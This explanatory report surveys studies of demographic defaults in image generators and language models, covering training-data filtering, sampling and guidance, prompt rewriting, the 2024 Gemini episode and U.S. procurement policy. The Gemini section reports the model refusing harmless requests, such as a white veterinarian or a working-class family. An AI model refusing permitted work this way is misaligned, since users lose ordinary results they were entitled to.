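### Who is in danger and who helps

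Portraits and job profiles show people one at a time. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead asked seven image generators for scenes with two roles, someone in danger and someone nearby who reacts. The generators included recent models such as GPT-Image-1.5, FLUX.2-pro and Seedream-5. The six emergencies were a drowning, a fall on a subway platform, a fall in the street, an apartment fire, a car accident and a flood. The team made 4,200 pictures of emergencies and 1,050 of matching ordinary scenes, and three AI models labelled the people in them by majority vote.

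Most of the prompts specified the bystander's gender, age or skin tone, so only the rest show who appears by default. For those prompts, men were 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders. More than half of the people in each role were middle-aged, while older people made up 8% of those in danger and 3% of bystanders. Medium skin was the most common, at 68% of those in danger and 50% of bystanders, and dark skin accounted for 5% and 6%.

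Tang and colleagues summarize this with a score that measures the average distance, in percentage points, between each group's share and an equal share. Emergencies scored 22.13 overall and ordinary scenes 13.82. The gap was widest for gender, at 27.3 against 15.5. Part of the age score comes from using equal shares as the reference, which would make a third of all people old. The two kinds of scene can still be compared because both use the same reference. The comparison suggests that audits of calm portraits understate how strongly a model defaults to one kind of person in narrative images.

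Overall scores ranged from 17.6 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to around 37 for Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.1-dev. For gender, the two highest-scoring models reached almost 45 out of a possible 50, so about 95% of the people they showed in a given role had the same gender. They are also the only two of the seven models that anyone can download, and the companies behind the other five may rewrite prompts before the model receives them. The steps between the scores suggest that each model contributed only a few dozen pictures from open prompts, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

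The models rarely drew old or dark-skinned bystanders by default, but when a prompt asked for them, they were the most likely to be shown helping. Older bystanders helped in 65% of pictures, compared with 56% for young ones, and dark-skinned bystanders helped in 67%, compared with 63% for light-skinned ones. Women were also a minority of bystanders by default, but when a prompt asked for a woman, she helped in only 56% of pictures, compared with 62% for a man. The clearest difference between the sexes was in physical intervention, such as reaching for the victim.

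### Leaving gender out

A writer can leave a character's gender unstated, which is much harder to do in a picture. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested how language models handle this choice. They gave six models the start of a children's story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place and the randomness setting, and collected 23,800 stories. They then used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal.

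In 57% of the stories, the model gave the animal no gender, either writing "it" or repeating the noun. The animal was male in 41% and female in 2%. More than half of the female characters were cats. The model wrote 3,400 stories about each animal, and the dog was female in 19 of its stories and the bear in 8.

People show the same tendency, but more weakly. In an earlier survey, 1,327 readers of the data journalism site The Pudding finished nearly the same story, always with a river as the destination. They made the animal female 13% of the time, male 40% and neither 47%. Finkley and colleagues conclude that people were six times as likely as the models to make the animal female, but this compares people's river stories with the models' stories about all four places. In river stories alone, the models made the animal female 2.8% of the time, so the ratio is closer to five. When they gave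 the animal a gender, people chose male three times out of four, and the models did so more than nine times out of ten.

The paper's title sums up its argument that neutral wording can do harm, because it looks fair while female characters disappear. The team suspects that AI companies have trained their models to avoid gender, but Walsh, the senior author, admits of the models in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that researchers "can only poke at them from the outside".

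Differences between the models only partly support the argument. OLMo 3, a freely available research model, left gender out most often, in 85% of its stories. Of the animals it did give a gender, 22% were female, close to the 25% in stories written by people. GPT-5.1 left gender out least often, in 33% of its stories, and only 3% of its gendered animals were female. If neutral wording were the reason female characters are missing, OLMo 3 should have had the lower female share. Banning neutral wording might therefore just produce more male animals.

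Neutral wording makes a skew easier to miss. Mistral Medium gave no gender in 72% of its stories, but it wrote only 9 female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. The male share rose from 40% in GPT-4o to 65% in the newer GPT-5.1. Raising the randomness setting, which is meant to make a model's writing more varied, left the balance of pronouns almost unchanged.

### Attributes that come together

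When a model invents a character, one detail given in the prompt can influence the others. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a low income or a religion, and a situation, such as going to a job interview, leaving the model to supply the rest. Three AI models then read each story and recorded 19 attributes of the main character.

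The team looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together at least twice as often as expected from the model's other stories. They found 1,580 pairs across all the models and languages, and asked 247 people in Britain which ones reinforced a harmful stereotype. By that test, every model produced harmful pairs, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts. On a web page about the study, Le Jeune and colleagues list 12 models in which characters who worked in business, finance or law were Jewish at nearly nine times the usual rate. Larger and more capable models did no better.

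These counts use each model's own stories as the baseline, so they do not show that a pair is more common in the stories than in real life. Some pairs, such as low income with little schooling, also occur together in reality, but the raters marked them as harmful because repeating them adds to the stigma. The total also depends on who did the rating. Ninety per cent of the panel was white, and British raters may well miss a phrase that is insulting only in Hindi or Ukrainian.

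An audit in English alone would miss many of the stereotypes, because they changed with the language. About half of a model's harmful pairs appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. They linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch stories shared many harmful pairs even though Dutch is not a Romance language, which suggests that the overlap comes more from shared culture than from shared grammar.

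### The default country

Prompts also leave open where a scene takes place. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five downloadable image generators on subjects ranging from houses and food to chefs, farmers and weddings. Some prompts named one of six countries (China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States) and others named none. The team converted each picture into a list of numbers describing its content, grouped similar pictures together, and compared how each country's pictures were spread across the groups. The two most similar sets were the American pictures and those with no country named, with a similarity of 0.892, followed by the Chinese and Korean pictures at 0.888. Both the American pictures and those with no country named also leaned towards modern scenes.

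The same audit gives reason to doubt that users can reliably correct this default by asking a model to edit the picture. The team told editing models to make a picture represent a given country, and repeated the instruction five times. Raters from that country scored the results for quality and cultural accuracy, and their scores fell sharply over the rounds. CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed level or rose slightly, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the decline.

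The team also asked two editing models to move a whole scene from one country to another and inspected the results by eye. The models often changed colours and added symbols but kept the person's original skin tone, especially when the new country was in Africa or Asia. They also tended to turn scenes set outside the United States into paintings or drawings, while American scenes stayed photographic. Editing a default image therefore leaves much of the default in place.

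### Which pictures people preferred

*BAFIS* also collected people's opinions of the pictures through a website, which showed visitors a prompt with up to four pictures from each of two unnamed models. Visitors voted on which model did better on bias, image quality and how well the pictures matched the prompt. Over a month the team collected 459 comparisons, each with one vote on each question, and converted the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

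| Model | White faces, English prompts | Rating on bias | Rating on image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 1114 | 868 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 70% | 1024 | 1042 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 1010 | 971 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 952 | 1176 |
| Playground 2.5 | 91% | 900 | 943 |

DALL-E 3 showed the most even mix of people and was rated the least biased, but it ranked last on image quality. FLUX.1-dev, which showed the second-highest share of white people, ranked first on quality and fourth on bias. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters comparing the two would pick FLUX.1-dev about 85% of the time on quality and DALL-E 3 about 72% of the time on bias. Anyone who collected only the quality votes would conclude that FLUX.1-dev was the best model.

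FLUX.1-dev's win does not show that people prefer white faces. *BAFIS* suggests it won because its pictures looked more like photographs. The evidence is also thin, with an average of about 46 votes per question for each of the ten pairs of models. The study collected no personal details about voters, so it is unknown whether different groups voted differently. The question about bias was ambiguous. It asked voters to judge the mix of people against what society expects, so a voter who expects nurses to be women could have rewarded a stereotype. In English, Midjourney finished slightly ahead of DALL-E 3 on bias, despite a much whiter set of faces.

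### Different answers from different models

If the default depends on the model, pooling results from several models understates the skew that someone using only one of them would see. The six generators in the hospital study made 71% of paramedics men overall, which sounds like a moderate skew, but the individual models ranged from 9% to 100%. For the emergency pictures, the score of 22.13 comes from pooling all seven models, while their separate scores average 26.93, because some of their skews cancelled out in the pooled results.

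Even models from the same company can differ widely. In the *StereoTales* stories, 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men. Both sets of characters are far more mixed than the profiles of workers, perhaps because most of these prompts did not mention a job.

Changing models can therefore change the gender of the person who appears, but it has much less effect on some other gaps. All four language models in the audit of workers filled their housekeeping jobs with Hispanic people. Although the models come from American, Chinese and French companies, they all understated the Black share at the median occupation by nearly the same amount, between 10.6 and 11.1 percentage points, when the real share there is only about 11%.

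## How training data and sampling turn a common group into the default

A generator's defaults begin with the pictures and captions it learns from. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used software to label people in roughly 400 million captioned web pictures. The software found nearly 200 million people who appeared large enough to label, and classified 42% of them as men and 35% as women. It classified about 28% as White, roughly four times the share it classified as Black, the next largest group, and could not assign a race to more than half.

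Men were therefore about 55% of those whose gender the software could label. That majority is too small to explain why Stable Diffusion XL made 91% of its doctors male. The rest of the gap must have more specific causes: which people appear with which words, which pictures remain after filtering, what is missing from captions, and how the program chooses among likely pictures.

### Which people go with which words

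For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the LAION-400M team measured the share of women in the pictures whose captions used each word. They then generated a hundred pictures per word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. In a linear fit, the share of women in the captioned pictures accounted for about 64% of the variation between words in the share of women in the generated ones. Those versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a larger collection that the team expected to be similar, so the true link may be somewhat stronger. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the captions went with pictures of people who weren't white.

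The fit shows that the data largely predict which words skew towards women in the model, but not whether the model's skew is stronger than the data's. A model that doubled every skew in the data would fit a line just as well.

Word associations can also override the largest group in the training data. In *T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025), nine people labelled pictures of ten professions from five image generators. In most professions, the Chinese model Qwen-Image drew 95% to 99% of people as East Asian, but it drew 98% of politicians as white. If the default followed the most common group in the data, the politicians would have been East Asian too. Sufian and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data, though they did not examine it.

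### What the filters remove

Web captions are often wrong or meaningless, so developers discard most of what they scrape. They often choose what to keep using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and its caption match. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from a public collection and kept the highest-scoring 30%.

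Among about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face, men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards. Men's share rose from about 59% to 62%, so the filter made an existing imbalance slightly worse. When the same pictures were labelled a second way, the rise was about two and a half percentage points. The filter removed women over twenty more often than men of the same age, but it removed girls less often than boys. It also dropped captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" more often than captions with other identity words.

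The mix of languages changed far more than the mix of genders did. English captions rose from 35.5% of the sample to roughly 57% of what remained, because 48% of them passed the filter, compared with 30% of all captions. This is unsurprising, since CLIP learned from English captions, but it means the filter removes pictures from much of the world because of the language of their captions.

The filter did not always favor the larger group. Pictures that CLIP associated with Black people passed more often than those it associated with white people, and pictures it associated with Asian people passed least often. Some of these differences may come from the source websites rather than the people pictured. Stock-photo sites, for example, had unusually high pass rates.

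Text filters also change which people are represented in a model's training data. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who made them, then tested ten filters on other pages from the same sites. One set of rules, first written for the language model Gopher, removed 16% of pages from counsellors' sites and 42% from jewellery designers'. Regional differences were smaller, with removal rates ranging from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for East Asia. Many pages in heavily filtered topics were lists of products, so their format probably triggered the filters. Lucy and colleagues chose not to infer site owners' gender or race, so their results show skew only by occupation and region.

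### Captions that name the unusual case

People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) searched the English captions in Stable Diffusion's training data for 62 occupations. Captions stated the person's gender for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones.

Suppose a collection contains photos of 800 male mechanics and 200 female ones, and the captions say "mechanic" without a gender for 70% of the men (560) and 32% of the women (64). Women are 20% of the mechanics but only about 10% of those captioned without a gender. A model that learned these captions perfectly would respond to "a photo of a mechanic" with a man about nine times out of ten.

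The same thing happens with engineers in the real data. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, but 40% among those whose captions stated a gender and 10% among those whose captions did not. Adding pictures of female engineers would therefore do little to change the default if their captions all said "female engineer".

Developers who generate new captions with a model, as Microsoft's team did for Lens, could remove this difference by having the captions mention everyone's gender or no one's. But a captioning model that has learned the human pattern would preserve the difference.

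### How sampling favors the likely answer

Sampling can turn a modest majority in a model's learned probabilities into a large one in its outputs. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance that a doctor is a man and a 40% chance that the doctor is a woman. Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the chances become about 88% and 12%.

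Smaller groups lose even more of their share. Three groups with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% would end up at about 97%, 3% and 0.01%, so the smallest would appear roughly once in 8,000 pictures. This arithmetic illustrates sharpening and is not a model of any one system.

Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how strongly they favor the most likely next words. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.2 raises them to the fifth power and then rescales them to sum to 1. If the next word must be "his" or "her", a temperature of 0.2 turns a 60:40 split into 88:12. But a low temperature can't be the main cause of every skew. Finkley and colleagues found that raising the temperature barely changed the balance of pronouns in children's stories, which suggests that the models they tested had already learned a very strong preference.

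Image generators use a different technique, called guidance. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction using the prompt and another using an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = empty + w × (prompt − empty)

The number w is the guidance scale. At 1, the program uses only the prediction for the prompt. Higher values make the picture match the prompt more closely, but they also exaggerate any difference, in either direction, between who appears for that prompt and who appears for an empty one. For example, if the prompt "doctor" produces more men than an empty prompt does, a higher w adds still more men.

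Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give a formula for the distribution that guidance aims at. In a simplified case, where all pictures of men fit the prompt equally well and so do all pictures of women, it becomes a rule about odds, meaning the number of men for every woman:

guided odds = empty odds × (prompt odds / empty odds)^w

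The table applies this rule to a prompt that produces 60% men without guidance.

| Men with an empty prompt | Men with the prompt, no guidance | Men with a guidance scale of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 97% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 60% | 20% |

When the empty prompt produces an even split, the result is the same 88% as in the earlier example, but when it produces 70% men, guidance turns the male majority into a minority. Real generators don't follow the rule exactly, but it explains why guidance may not always enlarge the biggest group.

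Kim and colleagues tested this in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, using four wordings for each of 25 occupations. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of men in 96.2% of cases where men are the majority of American workers in the occupation, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of cases where women are the majority. In both models, stronger guidance added women only when more than about 60% of an occupation's images already showed women at low guidance.

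The researchers concluded that both models lean towards women when the prompt is empty, so guidance pushes most jobs towards men. To test this, they shifted the empty prompt towards "male". The turning point moved to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2, which is good evidence that the empty prompt was responsible. They suggest that the female lean may be a side effect of developers' attempts to balance the data. If so, an attempt to include more women has made pictures of many jobs more male. Outsiders can't check this explanation because neither developer has published its training data.

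Stronger guidance affects race less predictably. In Stable Diffusion 3, it sometimes increased the largest racial group's share of images and sometimes a smaller group's, depending on the job.

The number of steps used to remove the noise also affects the bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (*How I Met Your Bias*, 2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only this number. The share of pictures that matched the male stereotype generally rose with more steps, ranging from 94.9% to 98.7%. Women therefore fell from about one lawyer in 20 to about one in 77. The bias kept growing long after an automatic measure of picture quality had stopped improving.

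### Whether models amplify their data

In 2023, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* reported that Stable Diffusion exaggerated stereotypes compared with real-world statistics. As Roos and colleagues point out, that comparison can't show whether the model exaggerated its training data or copied data that were already more skewed than reality.

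Seshadri and colleagues compared the model with its training pictures instead. To measure amplification for each occupation, they took the generated pictures' distance from an even gender split and subtracted the training pictures' distance. If women are 25% of engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. They generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts per occupation, then repeated the comparison using training pictures whose captions were progressively more like the prompts.

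| What they compared in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Open prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Open prompts with captions that state no gender | 8.66 |
| Open prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Open prompts with the most similar captions that state no gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as the prompts, only those that state no gender | 2.05 |

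About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing short, open prompts with a different kind of caption. The lowest figure, 0.68, slightly understates the model's own amplification, because a caption such as "young female mechanic" specifies the gender. The 2.05 for captions that state no gender is a better estimate.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that Stable Diffusion greatly exaggerates what it has learned, but it does not help people who type short prompts such as "a photo of a mechanic", as many do. Wording also matters among short prompts. Amplification in the fourth row was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone and 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" someone. *Debias Anything* (2026) quotes measurements in which women made up between 4% and 58% of the doctors generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on which of four prompts the testers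 used.

Guidance can still cause real amplification. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance, the share of red in the model's output was within about two percentage points of the training data. The gap grew as they increased guidance, and about two thirds of the change happened between the two lowest settings. Guidance probably affects fewer details with a long caption than with an open prompt, which would explain why Seshadri and colleagues found so little amplification when they used captions as prompts.

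The largest of these studies, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), analysed nearly 2.3 million pictures from five generators, covering everyday activities, places and objects as well as jobs. It again compared pictures with workforce statistics, using American figures for 365 occupations. The table shows how often the majority gender's share was larger in the pictures than in the workforce.

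| Model | Mostly male jobs that became more male | Mostly female jobs that became more female |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models exaggerated the male majority in most male-dominated jobs, while results for female-dominated jobs were mixed. According to the study, the Stable Diffusion models reduced female majorities more often than they increased them, but its figures show the opposite for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The study compares the models' outputs with the workforce rather than with their training data, so it doesn't settle whether the models amplify imbalances in that data.

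The imbalance between male and female jobs in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium fits the results of the guidance experiments. But guidance may not be the only cause, since Girrbach and colleagues ran Flux-Schnell with guidance turned off and found that it exaggerated the share of men in male-dominated jobs more often than any other model they tested. Flux-Schnell is a fast generator trained to imitate a larger one, so it may have absorbed the effects of guidance during training.

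Amplification of a majority in the training data can't explain some errors. In the audit by Gupta and Brown, women were 22% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 82% in the American workforce. Amplification would have made a female majority larger. Either the training pictures captioned "social worker" already showed mostly men, or the model or its sampling changed the balance. Gupta and Brown measured only the output, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

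### Generated pictures as training data

Generated pictures can become training data for later models. The Lens training collection includes some, and web scrapes will pick up others. Suppose that 60% of the doctors in real photographs are men and that a generator has raised that share to 88% in its output. If a tenth of the doctors in the next collection are generated, the share of men rises to about 63%. If half are generated, it rises to 74%, and the next model trains on that more skewed collection.

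The size of the effect depends on how many generated pictures remain after filtering and whether developers balance them first. A developer could also generate pictures of female mechanics to fill a gap, and caption them simply as "mechanic".

A related loop involves CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web. Developers used CLIP to choose what went into new collections, and researchers then trained new versions of CLIP on those collections. When Hong and colleagues tested this filter, a single pass raised men's share of the faces by about three percentage points.

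## Corrections made by the developer through prompts and fine-tuning

A developer can change who appears in a model's images without collecting new data or human ratings. One way is to change the prompt before it reaches the model, which requires no further training. The other is to fine-tune the model, training it further with a penalty when the mix of people in its images differs from a chosen target.

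### One rewrite, step by step

Suppose a user types "a photo of a doctor" into a product whose developer wants to show a range of people. The language model that rewrites the prompt works under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. A typical rewrite would go like this:

1. The language model checks whether the prompt asks for a person. It does.
2. It checks whether the user has stated a gender or race. The user hasn't.
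3. It picks from a list, either at random or according to set shares, and gets "South Asian" and "woman".
4. It changes the prompt to "a photo of a South Asian woman who is a doctor" and sends that to the image generator.
5. For the next picture, it picks again.

The generator's default for gender and race now hardly matters, because the prompt it receives already specifies both. The developer can change the list at any time without retraining anything.

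A user might also ask for "a photo of a German soldier in 1943". This prompt also describes a person without specifying race, so the language model continues to step 3. If the list has four equally likely racial groups, about 75 in 100 soldiers will not be white. The rewrite has no check for whether the rest of the prompt already determines who the people are. That check is harder than the other two because it requires knowledge of the world. A year, a uniform or a title such as "pope" can each be enough to determine this, and no list of forbidden words would cover every case.

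### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, and within three weeks some of the results had gone viral. An NPR report, Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), lists pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Gemini also often failed to fulfil requests for pictures of white people, and conservative commentators accused Google of bias against them. Google paused Gemini's generation of all pictures of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

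The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that people all over the world use Gemini, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. Google had tuned the feature to show one, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the soldiers. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have produced exactly that.

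Raghavan wrote of "tuning" and did not mention prompt rewriting, so Google may have changed the model, its instructions or both. A prompt rewriter that didn't check context would produce pictures like these, but that doesn't prove Google used one. A little evidence suggests that the variety came from something added on top of the image model. In *From Melting Pots to Misrepresentations*, Gautam, Venkit and Ghosh (2024) asked Imagen 2, the model underneath Gemini's feature, for "an upper class family", and the people it drew all seemed white and Western. It refused to draw "a working-class family" or "an upper-class Asian family", so Google's over-cautious filters did not block only pictures of white people. This evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and Imagen 2's filters may have differed from Gemini's.

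On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. Raghavan's post did not give the mix of people that Google was aiming for, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini also overshot that mix in ordinary cases such as the dog walker.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

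In July 2025 the same pictures became part of the case for Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed and the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires factual answers to factual questions and an admission of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

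The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI, and its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its leading example is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which the order blames on training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. According to Raghavan, Google wanted variety where the prompt allowed it, but failed to exclude prompts where it didn't fit. Checking the context of each prompt would fix the problem he described, but the order also objects to the attempt to add variety.

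The order covers only models that generate "natural-language responses", although its leading example involves pictures. The White House budget office extended it slightly in December 2025, when its director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to use the same guidance for image and voice tools "where practicable".

The neutrality principle covers only what developers do "intentionally", so a model that makes 91% of its doctors male because of its training data would not seem to breach it. A hidden instruction to vary the doctors might breach it, if an agency regarded the instruction as ideological. Publishing the instruction would reduce that risk, since the order lets vendors comply by disclosing their system prompts.

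Under the budget office's memo, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

Critics have objected to the policy for different reasons. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) welcomed the goal of unbiased government AI but thought the enforcement was weak. Vendors test their own models and receive the complaints about them, and agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's main example was Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which agencies continued to use after it repeated Holocaust denial talking points.

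Other critics objected to the standard itself when the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, turned it into a contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that complained about the draft. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

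The GSA released a milder clause around the start of October 2026 and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October, while formal rulemaking continues. The GSA dropped the list of principles and asked for "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that this phrase could mean very different things to different people.

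The order still binds federal buyers. On 20 October the Pentagon sent its purchasing offices contract templates and told them compliance was mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

### What hidden instructions do to the default

Many newer image generators have a built-in language model that interprets the user's prompt according to a system prompt and passes the result to the image-making part as numbers. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these generators with four that have no such language model. The study used 1,024 prompts, from "A botanist" to long descriptions, and made ten pictures for each. Its bias score is 0 when every group has an equal share and 1 when everyone belongs to the same group.

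The models with built-in language models were more skewed at every level of detail. They also differ from the others in size and training data, so this comparison can't show that the language model causes the skew. Changing the system prompt within a single model is a better test.

| Average bias score | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system prompt | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| No system prompt | 0.890 | 0.867 |
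| System prompt written for each request (FairPro) | 0.844 | 0.790 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the score by only about 0.01, so most of the skew must come from elsewhere in these models. Park and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from how the language model interprets neutral prompts. When they had it write out its interpretations, gendered terms often appeared, but these were much rarer without the system prompt. The written interpretations and the finished pictures agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rate of agreement expected by chance, which could be high if most of the people in both are men.

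FairPro is meant to reduce bias by having the language model first identify which stereotypes a request might trigger, then write a new system prompt for that request. It keeps any attribute the user stated and encourages variety in the rest. The method needs no training and increases computation by about 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5. With FairPro, SANA1.5's pictures matched plain job-title prompts slightly less well, scoring 0.262 compared with 0.275 without it.

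FairPro reduced gender bias more than age bias. In Qwen-Image, the gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816, while the age score fell only from 0.978 to 0.958. If the score is the usual straight-line distance from equal shares across the study's three gender categories, the drop in the gender score is roughly equivalent to the most common gender falling from 95 to 87 of every 100 people.

General fairness instructions worked badly. When the team gave the models one fixed fairness instruction for every job title, the bias score rose from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA1.5. Rewriting the user's prompt changed the scores by less than 0.01 in either model. One such rewrite turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which still doesn't specify the person's gender or race, so the model fills them in as before.

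Naming one attribute in a prompt can also narrow the range of the others. Scores rose when the prompt named a single attribute, even though the team excluded that attribute from the score. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair. A prompt rewriter that adds only gender could therefore reduce racial variety.

### Asking for diversity in general terms

In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested a more explicit instruction on five image generators. They expanded prompts such as "A CEO in an office" to ask for a single person, a realistic style, no stereotypes, and diversity of gender and ethnicity "across the batch". For each of five jobs, they made ten pictures with the instruction and ten without it, and people labelled the results.

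The team concluded that Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo diversified their outputs strongly, DALL-E 3 responded little and Grok-2 often overcorrected. The table averages the team's figures over the five jobs, first without the instruction and then with it. The middle column shows how far, on average, the share of women in each job was from 50%.

| Model | Share of women | Distance from an even gender split, in points | Share of the largest racial group |
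|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% → 72% | 22 → 30 | 84% → 74% |
| Imagen 4 | 58% → 84% | 32 → 38 | 86% → 70% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% → 60% | 31 → 30 | 76% → 60% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% → 78% | 50 → 36 | 90% → 90% |
| Grok-2 | 40% → 82% | 50 → 48 | 70% → 62% |

The instruction increased the share of women in every model, but only Stable Diffusion XL Turbo moved clearly closer to an even split within each job. Its racial mix became no more varied. In some jobs, the instruction replaced one uniform group with another. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's ten nurses were all white without the instruction and all Black with it, while its teachers went from all white to all Asian. Grok-2's software engineers went from all men to all women.

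The instruction worked most clearly for FLUX.1-dev's software engineers, who went from all men and 70% white to 43% women, with equal shares of the three racial groups. But the share of women among the same model's CEOs fell from 56% to 33%. With only ten pictures per cell, a change of that size could easily be due to chance, though a switch from no women to all women could not.

The wording of the instruction probably explains many of the reversals. A generator that makes one picture at a time, as in the sample code that Raza and colleagues published, has no information about the rest of the batch and so cannot balance it. It can only apply "diversity" to the one person it is drawing, so if the word makes a Black woman more likely in one picture, it does the same in all ten.

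### Letting the user choose the mix

Nizam and Davis avoid this problem by dividing the batch before the generator starts. Their system, proposed in April 2026, lets the user choose a target such as equal shares, American statistics or a custom mix. If the user asks for statistics, GPT-4o supplies them with its sources and a confidence score. In the paper's example, it gives the mix for doctors as 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. For a hundred pictures, the program would send the generator 55 prompts for a white doctor, 20 for an Asian doctor, 6 for a Black doctor and 19 for the other groups.

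Some prompts, such as "a smiling person" or "a person suspected of a crime", have no suitable statistics. For these, the program gives six skin types equal shares unless the user sets different ones. The unmodified generator gave more than 80% of smiling people one of the two lightest skin types, while crime suspects tended to have dark skin. With the equal target, each skin type's share of the suspects was within two percentage points of the target.

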